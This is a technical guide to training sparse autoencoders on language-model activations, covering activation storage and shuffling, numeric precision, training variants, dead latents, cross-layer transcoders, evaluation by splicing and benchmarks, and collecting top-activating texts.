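A training run may not need a fresh activation at every step. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the number of training tokens fixed and varied how many of the activations were unique, repeating the smallest sets 128 times. These are the results for 1.28 billion training tokens, where storing every activation in bf16 would take 10.5 TB.

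| Latents in the SAE | Unique activations needed | Passes over them | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 0.16 TB |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 0.33 TB |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 0.66 TB |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1.3 TB |

"Needed" here means the smallest tested set of activations whose explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs) came within 0.005 of the best result. Tightening that tolerance to 0.0025 often doubled the number needed. Mathematical text required twice as many activations as Python code. Each result in the main grid comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

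Replay saves less computation than storage, because the SAE still processes every training token. With $N$ training tokens, $U$ unique activations, and costs per token of $C_{\text{gen}}$ for the model and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ for the SAE, the saving is

$$\frac{N(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

If the model uses four times as much computation per token as the SAE, the setup in the first row of the table needs 64 times less storage but only 4.7 times less computation. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times.

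Rare features are the main reason for caution. If a feature occurs independently on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a set of $U$ activations contains no examples of it with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs on one token in ten million, a set of 20 million has no examples 14% of the time and otherwise usually has only a few, which the SAE trains on 64 times each. This would barely change the explained variance. Anyone looking for rare behaviour should store more activations than the table suggests.

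### Mixing activations in memory

Neighbouring tokens in a document share a topic, language and style, so their activations are correlated. If activations arrive in document order, a batch of 4,096 may come from only 16 texts, and each update pulls the SAE towards whatever those texts are about. *How to shuffle a big dataset*, a post by the trading firm Jane Street, gives the example of a classifier that trains on 50,000 cats and then 50,000 dogs, so it first learns to label everything a cat and then switches to labelling everything a dog.

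The usual remedy is a shuffle buffer. SAELens, a library for training SAEs, provides one called `mixing_buffer`, which works as follows:

1. The model runs until the buffer is full.
2. The code shuffles the whole buffer.
3. It serves half of the activations to the trainer in batches and keeps the other half.
4. The model runs again to refill the empty half, and the code reshuffles everything.

Keeping half of the buffer means that new activations always mix with older ones. The SAELens tutorial *Training SAEs* uses 64 batches of 16 prompts with 256 tokens each, so the buffer holds 262,144 activations from 1,024 prompts. A training batch of 4,096 activations contains about four tokens from each prompt instead of 256. At Gemma 2 2B's width, the buffer takes 2.4 GB in fp32.

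An activation stays in the buffer for two rounds on average, so the buffer only mixes activations from texts that are close together in the dataset. If the dataset has all its English articles first and all its Python code last, the SAE trains on them in that order, however well the buffer shuffles. The easiest fix is to shuffle the texts before running the model, because token IDs take so little space.

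It isn't clear how thorough the shuffle has to be. The Gemma Scope team shuffled activations in buckets of about a million and guessed that a perfect shuffle wouldn't help much, but didn't test this. McDougall and colleagues used the same method for Gemma Scope 2.

### Shuffling a dataset that doesn't fit in memory

Reading stored activations from disk in random order shuffles them completely, but it is slow. On Jane Street's dataset of 220 million compressed examples, reading one random example at a time would have taken 2.75 years. A two-pass shuffle that reads and writes only in long contiguous runs took about a day.

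The first pass appends each activation to one of $M$ files, chosen at random. The second pass loads one file at a time, shuffles it in memory and writes it out. With a billion Gemma 2 2B activations and 100 files, each file holds about 10 million activations, or 46 GB.

The result is a fully random order, because the procedure is equivalent to giving every activation a random number between 0 and 1 and sorting by it. Choosing one of 100 files corresponds to sorting by the first two decimal digits, and shuffling within the file corresponds to sorting by the rest. File sizes vary only slightly. Their standard deviation is about the square root of the expected count, or 3,200 activations here, so 0.2% of spare room covers six standard deviations.

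The harvesting code can do the first shuffling pass by writing each activation straight to a randomly chosen file, and the trainer can do the second by shuffling each file when it loads it, so neither pass needs a separate job. For a dictionary that spans several layers, the code must make the same random choices for every layer, or row 500 in one layer's file will belong to a different token from row 500 in another's.

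Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how the company arrived at this method. At first, Anthropic divided the output among several jobs, each of which read the entire dataset to find its share. This took hours and later days, and by the time of the company's 2023 paper on SAEs, the dataset had reached 100 TB. Anthropic then adopted Jane Street's approach and extended it to more passes. If each job can hold 100 GB in memory and writes 100 files, each extra pass multiplies the largest dataset the method can handle by 100. One pass handles 100 GB, two handle 10 TB and three handle 1 PB.

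### How current libraries obtain activations

SAELens normally runs the model during training and passes the activations through a buffer, though it can also read cached activations from disk. The `dictionary_learning` library fills a similar buffer by running the model through nnsight. EleutherAI's Sparsify computes activations during training and has no disk cache, so it needs no storage for them even with very large models, but it must run the model again to try a new setting. saev, a library from Ohio State University, always writes activations to disk first.

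Custom data code must handle padding as carefully as any batched experiment. An example in SAELens' guide pads every film review to 256 tokens and puts all positions into the buffer. Unless the researcher drops the masked positions, a 100-token review adds 156 padding positions to the training data.

### Files, shards and reading speed

An SAE is a shallow network that trains quickly, so reading activations from disk can easily become the bottleneck. *Gemma Scope* reports a step time of 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 latents. A batch of 4,096 fp32 activations from Gemma 2 9B takes up 59 MB, so the disk must supply 1.3 GB per second to keep up with training.

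When several SAEs train on the same site, each would need that much. Gemma Scope therefore used shared servers that each read their own slice of the data and kept a buffer of batches for all the trainers. If one trainer fell behind, the servers could go through the dataset again to supply the batches it had missed. The drawback is that different SAEs saw different data in different orders.

The team stored the activations as raw bytes in files (shards) of 10–20 GiB. Every activation has the same length, so any row's position is easy to calculate. For example, in bf16 at width 2,304, row $i$ starts at byte $4{,}608\,i$. A program can then memory-map the file, so the operating system loads only the parts the program reads.

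Raw bytes don't record their number format. If a program reads bf16 data as fp16, every 1 becomes 1.875 and every 100 becomes about 3.4, and the program raises no error. NumPy has no built-in bf16 type, so people often save bf16 data as 16-bit integers, and the file's header then gives the wrong type. The safetensors format avoids this because it supports bf16 and stores each tensor's type and shape.

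If shards are small enough that two fit in memory, one can load while the SAE trains on the other. For data in cloud storage, *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* uses separate processes to download the data into shared memory, where the training process reads it.

### What reduced precision loses

If the model runs in bf16, saving its activations in fp32 doubles the file size without adding any information. Converting them to fp16 is risky for a model like Gemma, whose activations can exceed the format's range.

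Storing 8 bits per entry halves the size again, but a few very large entries can cause the rest to be rounded to zero. Suppose one entry is 3,000 and the rest are around 1. With 127 steps on each side of zero, neighbouring values are about 24 apart, so every ordinary entry becomes 0. Multiplying the vector by a rotation matrix before rounding spreads the large entry over all the others. In a vector of 4,096 entries, the large entry then contributes about 47 to the size of each, and the steps shrink to about 0.4. The loading code reverses the rotation.

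*How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) measured how compressing activations affects an SAE trained on them. On a set of GPT-2 activations, an SAE trained on the fp16 version had 60.6% of the features of the one trained on fp32. Much of this loss may not be specific to compression. When Yeung changed only one value in a million, by the smallest step that fp32 allows, the new SAE had only 70.5% of the original features. An SAE trained with a new random seed had 23.0%.

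Most of the apparent loss therefore comes from SAE training's sensitivity to tiny changes, so the 70.5% is the fair baseline for a compressed format. This sensitivity is also a reason to store activations. Recomputing them at another batch size changes them by far more than Yeung's smallest edit, so two SAEs trained on recomputed activations will probably differ in some features even with the same seed.

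Yeung also passed compressed activations through an SAE already trained on the originals. Here the results did follow the precision of the format, and the distance between original and compressed vectors ranked the formats almost identically. Measuring that distance takes little compute and is enough to choose between formats. At the smallest budget, running the model in bf16 lost slightly more features than storing activations in rotated 8-bit form, so a project that already accepts a bf16 forward pass has little reason to reject 8-bit storage outright.

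Lossless compression preserves activations exactly but saves less space than lossy compression, because the mantissa bits are close to random. It can also slow down reading. In Jane Street's tests, sequential reading took 120 microseconds per example from compressed files and 15 from uncompressed files on a local drive, though part of the difference comes from the compressed files being on a different drive.

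### The metadata each file needs

An activation file can outlast the script that made it, so the file has to identify its own contents.

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model and exact revision | A later download under the same name may have different weights |
| Hook point, library and version | The streams entering layers 5 and 6 have the same shape |
| Weight processing | An SAE may receive centred activations when it needs raw ones |
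| Number format of the model and the file | The bytes may decode to wrong numbers |
| Tokenizer, start marker and chat template | Positions no longer match the words |
| Dataset revision, and each row's document ID, position and token ID | Nobody can trace an activation to its text |
| Dropped tokens and any rescaling | Vector lengths and averages aren't comparable with other data |

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports its setup well, specifying the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, bf16 for the model, fp32 for the SAEs and version 6.51.1 of SAELens.

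saev names its files by a hash of the experiment's configuration, according to OSU NLP Group's *saev Sharded Activation File Protocol*. Two runs with different configurations therefore never share files. The hash protects only against differences that the configuration records. If a library update changes what a hook returns and the configuration omits the library version, old and new activations will get the same name.

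The document ID and position are the most important entries, because researchers can use them to recover some of the others. If the hook point is missing, a researcher can run the model on a few of the documents, save the activations at every candidate site and see which ones match the file. Once the rows are shuffled, a researcher without IDs can't do this, find the text that activated a latent, or keep each document's tokens from being split between the training and test data. An 8-byte document ID, a 4-byte position and a 4-byte token ID add 16 bytes to each 4,608-byte activation, or 0.35%.

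## How do you train a sparse autoencoder efficiently?

The trainer receives activations in shuffled batches, either from disk or straight from the model. The training loop for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes only a few lines of code. Most of the compute goes into running the language model when the SAE has a few thousand latents, but into multiplying by zeros when it has a million, so the two cases need different optimisations.

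### The training loop

Each step takes a batch of activations $h$ of width $d$ and does the following:

1. Normalise: $x = s\,h$, where $s$ is one fixed number that makes the average length $\sqrt{d}$.
2. Encode: $z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$.
3. Select: $f = \sigma(z)$, which sets most entries to zero.
4. Decode: $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$.
5. Compute the loss, update the weights, and rescale each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to length 1.

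Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the loss in a general form that covers most SAEs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

$S$ penalises activations that aren't sparse, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ helps latents that have stopped activating. Many designs leave out one or both.

Normalising lets the same learning rate and penalty work at different layers. Anyone who uses the SAE later has to multiply activations by the same $s$ and divide the reconstruction by it. The code for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) instead subtracts each vector's mean and scales the vector to length 1. Every token then counts equally, but the code has to save each token's mean and length to turn a reconstruction back into an activation.

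Rescaling the decoder matters most when $S$ is the sum of the latents' values. Without it, the SAE could halve every latent and double every decoder column, which lowers the penalty without making the latents any sparser.

### What TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka change

Most variants differ only in the selection step. Suppose an SAE has four latents, with pre-activations $z$ of (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, −1) on token A and (0.25, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5) on token B.

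| Variant | Selection rule | Kept for A | Kept for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Every positive value | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.1 |
| TopK, $k=2$ | The $k$ largest for each token | 2.0, 0.9 | 0.25, 0.1 |
| BatchTopK, 2 per token on average | The largest in the whole batch | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | Values above each latent's threshold | 2.0, 0.9 | None |

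The L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' values. It shrinks every active latent towards zero, including those that should be large. TopK needs no penalty and sets the number of active latents per token (L0) exactly, but it gives a simple token as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK sets only the average L0, so the number can vary between tokens.

JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent and usually penalises the number of active latents (L0). A small change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes the output, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The backward pass therefore treats the jump as a narrow ramp (a straight-through estimator). The final L0 is hard to predict from the penalty coefficient, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a controller that adjusts the coefficient during training until L0 reaches its target.

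A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss instead. It picks several prefix sizes, say the first 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 latents, and requires each prefix to reconstruct the activation by itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\big(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. The early latents contribute to every term, so they tend to learn common, general concepts. The code can build each reconstruction by adding to the previous one, so additional prefixes take little arithmetic.

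### BatchTopK needs a threshold at inference

After training, a researcher may want to run a BatchTopK SAE on a single prompt, without a suitable batch to select latents from. Leaving the SAE in training mode raises no error, but it makes a prompt's latents depend on the other prompts in its batch. In the example, token B would keep both positive latents if the SAE ran on it alone.

The solution is to estimate a threshold from training batches and then use the SAE like a JumpReLU SAE. This estimate can be biased. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such a bias with a cross-layer transcoder, a larger relative of the SAE. They estimated a separate threshold for each latent by taking its smallest value that survived selection in each batch and averaging over 1,000 batches, leaving out those in which the latent never survived.

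Suppose the cutoff is normally about 1, but a rare latent is kept in only one of the thousand batches, with a value of 5. Its threshold becomes 5, so the SAE later discards an activation of 3 that training would have kept. In Zhuo and colleagues' model, the average L0 fell from 360 in training to 289 at inference. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 26.98% to 29.04%, although the data also changed from training to validation text.

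A single threshold for all latents avoids this particular bias, because every batch has a smallest surviving value. In either case, it's worth comparing L0 at inference with L0 in training before using the SAE.

### Where the compute goes

A dense training step involves six matrix products of the same size. Two are the forward passes through the encoder and decoder. The other four compute gradients for the two weight matrices, the latents and the input (needed for $b_{\text{dec}}$). Each takes $2dn$ floating-point operations (FLOP) per token, where $n$ is the number of latents:

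$$6 \times 2dn = 12 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 0.45 \text{ GFLOP}$$

Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304 and 2.6 billion parameters. Its forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 5.2 GFLOP per token. If the model runs in full for every training token, it accounts for 92% of the compute, so optimising the SAE code hardly helps.

Stopping the model at the hooked layer helps much more. If that layer is halfway up, the forward pass takes about 2.0 GFLOP per token, which is less than half the total because it also skips the unembedding (about 1.2 GFLOP). Eight SAEs that share these activations need 2.0 + 8 × 0.45 = 5.6 GFLOP per token, about the same as one SAE with a full forward pass.

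With a million latents, the proportions reverse.

| Per SAE | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 75 million | 4.8 billion |
| Dense training, per token | 0.45 GFLOP | 29 GFLOP |
| Ideal sparse training, per token | 0.08 GFLOP | 4.8 GFLOP |
| Weights, gradients and Adam's averages in fp32 | 1.2 GB | 77 GB |

The larger SAE takes almost six times as much compute per token as a full pass through the model. Its training state alone would nearly fill an 80 GB GPU.

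### Sparse kernels and sharding

If 64 of a million latents are active, nearly all of a dense decoder's work is multiplication by zero. A sparse decoder looks up only the 64 columns it needs. PyTorch has a function for this, originally meant for word embeddings:

```python
values, index = z.topk(k, dim=-1)
x_hat = F.embedding_bag(index, W_dec_rows, mode="sum",
                        per_sample_weights=values.relu()) + b_dec
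```

`W_dec_rows` is the decoder stored with one row per latent, so that each lookup reads one contiguous block of memory. The gradient computation also uses only the active latents. The encoder's forward pass must stay dense, because the code has to compute every pre-activation to find the largest ones. That leaves one dense product out of six, which is why Gao and colleagues put the theoretical gain at up to a factor of six.

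"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents that was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, using sparse kernels and split across 512 GPUs. The paper gives an estimate that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest sizes.

Sparse lookups use the GPU less efficiently than dense products, so they can be slower when too many latents are active. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tested a cross-layer transcoder of width 2,048. Sparse decoding was faster below roughly 20 active latents when the dictionary was 8 times the model's width, 50 at 16 times and 100 at 32 times. Their library monitors L0 and switches to the sparse kernel once L0 is low enough. A small SAE with an L0 of 64 may therefore train faster with dense code.

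When an SAE is too big for one GPU, the usual approach is to split the latents across GPUs. Each GPU then computes its latents' contribution to every reconstruction, and the GPUs have to add up these full-width vectors for every token. Zhuo and colleagues split the encoder the same way but split the decoder by output entries. The GPUs then exchange only the indices and values of the active latents, and each one computes its own slice of the reconstruction.

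On 128 GPUs, the new layout and sparse kernels together cut the time for a training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a factor of 2.9. The new layout alone, still with dense products, cut it to 0.552 seconds, so about 70% of the saving came from moving less data.

### Why latents die

A dead latent is one that no longer activates on any input. Once a latent is dead, ordinary training can't revive it directly, because the gradient of its decoder column is proportional to its activation:

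$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i^{\text{dec}}} = f_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat{x}}$$

If $f_i = 0$ on every token, the latent's decoder column gets no gradient. Its encoder weights get none either, because the selection step blocks it. The latent can become active again only if changes elsewhere, such as in the shared bias, happen to raise its pre-activation.

Latents usually die early in training, when the weights change quickly and a few latents account for most of the selections. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Their 16-million-latent SAE, trained with countermeasures, had only 7% dead latents.

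Most of that improvement came from two changes. The first is to start each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so that a latent initially responds to the direction it writes. The weights are free to diverge afterwards. The other is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

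To compute $\hat{e}$, the code selects the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512, and decodes only those. The auxiliary loss has a weight of $\alpha = 1/32$ and adds about 10% to the compute. At large scale it occasionally became NaN, so the code set it to zero on those steps. Without a log of how often this happens, a persistent numerical problem could go unnoticed.

Resampling is an older remedy for dead latents. The training code periodically gives them new weights, often pointing towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. It also has to reset Adam's running averages for those weights, because the averages were computed from the old weights' gradients.

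Reducing L0 gradually also helps. Zhuo and colleagues start with 3,600 active latents per token and reduce the number to 360 over the first quarter of training. When L0 fell too fast in their JumpReLU runs, many latents died. Low L0 targets are harder to train for in general. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), dead latents took much longer to revive in SAEs with a lower $k$, especially those with many latents.

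The reported share of dead latents depends on how many tokens a latent must go without activating before it counts as dead. Gao and colleagues use 10 million. A working latent that activates independently on an average of one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of not activating in that span. Training on a narrow dataset can also make useful latents look dead, so it's best to count dead latents on varied text.

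### Learning rate, batch size and outliers

Gao and colleagues found that the largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents, $n$. Going from 16,384 latents to a million, a factor of 64, means dividing the learning rate by 8. For GPT-2, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$, so the larger SAE would need about 12 times as many.

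With the right settings, training reached the same final loss at different batch sizes. Earlier projects used 2,048 or 4,096 tokens per batch, which is convenient on one GPU. Gao and colleagues used 131,072, mainly because large batches divide well among many GPUs.

Large SAEs also need a smaller value for Adam's epsilon, the constant that prevents division by zero. For a steady gradient $g$, Adam's step is roughly

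$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

Averaging the loss over a batch makes the gradients very small. If a gradient has magnitude $10^{-9}$, PyTorch's default Adam $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ reduces the step to 9% of its intended size. Gao and colleagues used $\epsilon = 6.25 \times 10^{-10}$, which gives 62%. With the default, training would look slow, and the cause would not appear in the logs.

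Tokens with massive activations, usually the first in a text, can dominate the squared error. During both training and evaluation, Zhuo and colleagues drop any token whose vector at any layer is more than 20 times as long as the batch average. Anyone using the resulting SAE should leave those tokens' original activations in place.

### Which parts need fp32

The big matrix products can usually run in bf16, but the weights should be stored in fp32. A decoder column with norm 1 and 2,304 entries has entries of about 0.02 in size, where neighbouring bf16 values are 0.00012 apart. Zhuo and colleagues' learning rate ends at 0.000008, and Adam typically changes a weight by no more than about that amount per step. If the weights were stored in bf16, updates this small would be rounded away, and training would stall without raising an error.

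Adam's averages and the subtraction $x - \hat{x}$ should be in fp32 for the same reason. When an SAE leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, the error vector is a tenth as long as the activation, so a 0.4% rounding error in $x$ is 4% of the error the SAE learns from.

### Fine-tuning on the model's predictions

Squared error weights every direction in an activation equally, though some affect the model's output far more than others. Gao and colleagues mention an alternative, proposed by Braun and others, that trains the SAE to preserve the model's predictions. It replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and minimises the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones.

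For an SAE halfway up Gemma 2 2B, this end-to-end training takes about 12 GFLOP per token, compared with 2.5 for ordinary training. Each token needs a full forward pass for the original predictions (5.2 GFLOP), a second forward pass through the upper half (3.2) and a backward pass through it (another 3.2), and the SAE accounts for the rest. End-to-end training also can't use shuffled activations, because the upper layers need whole texts.

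A short end-to-end phase takes less compute, adding about a fifth to the total if it would cover only the last 5% of tokens. However, it can be harder to keep stable than training on squared error. Draye and colleagues got unstable, noisy results when they tried to optimise a related measure directly, the share of a model's computation that passes through features.

### Training cross-layer transcoders

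Unlike the transcoders described earlier, a cross-layer transcoder uses the latents at each layer to help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l' \to l} f^{\,l'}$$

One latent can then represent a concept that would otherwise need separate latents at several layers, which makes attribution graphs smaller. However, every pair of layers needs a decoder, including each layer paired with itself, so $L$ layers require $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders.

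Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. With 65,536 latents per layer, the transcoder has 152 matrices and 20 billion parameters, while the model itself has just over one billion. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, with the latents divided among them. As far as they know, theirs was the first open-source implementation to handle a model of this size. The transcoder typically explains 70–80% of the variance.

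Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B has about 94 billion parameters by the same count, and they have released the weights. They also tested ways to divide 360 active latents per token among the model's 36 layers. With 10 in each layer, the FVU was over 40% in layers 15–19 but under 4% in the last layer. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, instead picks the 360 largest latents across all layers. On average, it gave layer 16 about 14 latents and the last layer fewer than one. Overall FVU fell only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%, and it rose in the last nine layers.

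JumpReLU did much worse in the same comparison. It left 41.2% of latents dead, compared with about 3% for the TopK versions, and its FVU was 32.17% even though its L0 stalled at 452 instead of reaching 360. The gap probably comes more from the training recipe than from JumpReLU itself, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found JumpReLU and BatchTopK nearly equal for SAEs on artificial data. Still, the result suggests that JumpReLU can need a lot of tuning.

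Software support varies by type of transcoder. In April 2026, the open library circuit-tracer, which computes attribution graphs, added support for TopK transcoders, but only those trained on one layer at a time (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

The basic measurements on held-out text are L0 and the FVU, which is the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

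$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Two SAEs are comparable only at similar L0, because more active latents make reconstruction easier.

The next test is splicing, which replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction during the forward pass and measures how much the model's loss rises. Many papers report this as the share of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss with the activation set to zero and 100% is the original loss. Suppose the original loss is 2.5, zeroing the activation raises it to 12.5, and splicing raises it to 2.7. The share recovered is (12.5 − 2.7)/(12.5 − 2.5) = 98%.

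The fraction of loss recovered, measured relative to zeroing the residual stream, overstates an SAE's quality because zeroing damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The increase in loss, here 0.2, is more informative to report.

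An intervention should usually keep the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct. Otherwise its effect includes the damage from splicing. The following function covers both uses:

```python
def splice(h, edit=None, keep_error=True):
    x = h.float() * s
    f = sae.encode(x)
    error = x - sae.decode(f)
    if edit is not None:
        f = edit(f)
    x_new = sae.decode(f)
    if keep_error:
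        x_new = x_new + error
    return (x_new / s).to(h.dtype)
```

With no edit and `keep_error=True`, the logits must match the original ones to within the noise floor. If they don't, the code may be missing the division by $s$ or writing to the wrong site. This test would not detect an error term computed after the edit instead of before it. In that case the error term would cancel the edit exactly, so no intervention would have any effect.

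Even an SAE with random weights passes the error-term test, because the error term makes up for whatever the SAE gets wrong. The test therefore only checks the code that inserts the SAE into the model. Measuring the added loss with `keep_error=False` shows whether the SAE suits these activations, and is usually the only way a researcher will notice that they loaded an SAE for the wrong layer or the wrong weight processing.

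The same distinction applies to transcoders. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, with 589,824 latents and an L0 of 79, reached a token accuracy of 59%. For its attribution graphs, Goodfire used a local replacement model, which adds the reconstruction errors back to recover the original MLP outputs on the prompt being studied. Because the errors are added back, exact agreement with the original output is not evidence that the features explain the computation.

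### What SAEBench can distinguish

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each. SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite, therefore tests what researchers can do with the latents. For example, sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a handful of latents.

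*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six benchmark tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two scores from single runs must be before the difference is likely to be real.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
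| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests remove latents and measure whether a classifier loses the intended information. Chanin recommends avoiding both. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. On artificial data, an SAE built from the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

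Even if a metric has low noise on one SAE, it may not reliably compare similar SAEs, because training also adds randomness. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed a difference between versions that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27 metrics, a different version scored best with each seed. If a paper trains each design only once, a small gain on such a metric may come from the seed rather than the design.

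### SynthSAEBench and its disputed rankings

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so SAEBench can't measure whether an SAE has found them. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses artificial activations with known features instead. It defines 16,384 features as directions in a 768-dimensional space and makes each activation by adding up a random subset of them, 34 on average. Some features occur together, and others form hierarchies in which "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. Training an SAE with the recommended 4,096 latents takes 15–20 minutes on one H100.

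Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one before choosing the next, reconstructed best, so someone who chose an architecture by FVU alone would have picked them. But they recovered the true features poorly. Their reconstruction improved when the true directions overlapped more, apparently because they used accidental overlaps to reduce the error.

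The best SAE's latents detected the true features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, while ordinary supervised classifiers reached 0.974. These activations are sums of a few fixed directions, so features that take some other form can't explain the shortfall.

The ranking of architectures is less certain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also ran SynthSAEBench and got nearly the opposite order. With 100 active latents, about three times the true number of active features, TopK scored 0.825 for feature recovery and Matryoshka came last with 0.375. The high number of active latents, a different similarity measure or different training settings could explain the disagreement. The paper also recommends training baselines with frozen random weights alongside any new design.

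These results favour choosing an established variant for convenience over pursuing small benchmark gains. TopK is the easiest to train at a known L0, and BatchTopK is a good choice when tokens differ greatly in complexity. To claim that a new variant is better, a researcher should train both the new and established variants with several seeds at the same L0 and show that the gap between variants is larger than the gap between seeds.

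## How do you find and display the texts that activate a feature most?

To work out what an SAE latent responds to, researchers usually start with the texts that activate it most. Finding these texts takes little code and one pass over a large corpus. Displaying them correctly and interpreting them cautiously are harder, because a coherent list of examples is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Keeping a running top 20

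Saving every latent's value on every token and sorting afterwards would take an enormous amount of space. A streaming algorithm keeps only a short list for each latent:

1. Run the model on a batch of texts and encode the activations with the SAE.
2. For each latent, find the strongest token in each text.
3. Add these values to the latent's current top 20, with their document IDs and positions.
4. Keep the 20 highest and discard the rest.

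```python
best = torch.full((n_latents, k), float("-inf"))
where = torch.zeros((n_latents, k, 2), dtype=torch.long)

for doc_ids, batch in loader:
    f = sae.encode(residual(batch))              # text, position, latent
    pads = ~batch["attention_mask"].bool()
    f = f.masked_fill(pads[..., None], float("-inf"))
    peak, pos = f.max(dim=1)                     # text, latent
    new = torch.stack([doc_ids[:, None].expand_as(pos), pos], dim=-1)
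    values = torch.cat([best, peak.T], dim=1)
    places = torch.cat([where, new.transpose(0, 1)], dim=1)
    best, keep = values.topk(k, dim=1)
    where = places.gather(1, keep[..., None].expand(-1, -1, 2))
```

Each entry takes 20 bytes (a 4-byte value and two 8-byte integers), so the 20-entry lists for 16,384 latents take 6.6 MB. The SAE's output for a batch of 64 texts of 128 tokens takes 537 MB in fp32, so the batch size determines how much memory the job needs. If a latent was active in fewer than 20 texts, its list ends with zeros, which the display should leave out.

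With several GPUs, each one processes different texts and keeps its own list of the top 20 for each latent. At the end, the code joins the lists for each latent and takes the top 20 again. Except for ties, the result is exact, because a text in the overall top 20 has at most 19 texts above it and so must also be in the top 20 on its own GPU. Ties are common in bf16, and sorting tied texts by document ID makes the result repeatable.

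### What a full index adds

A top-20 list covers a tiny part of a latent's activity. If 64 of 16,384 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on 0.39% of tokens, or 3.9 million in every billion. The alternative is to store every nonzero activation as a 4-byte index and a 2-byte value.

| Stored for a billion tokens | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 per latent | 16,384 × 20 × 20 bytes | 6.6 MB |
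| Active values only | 10⁹ × 64 × 6 bytes | 384 GB |
| All values | 10⁹ × 16,384 × 2 bytes | 33 TB |

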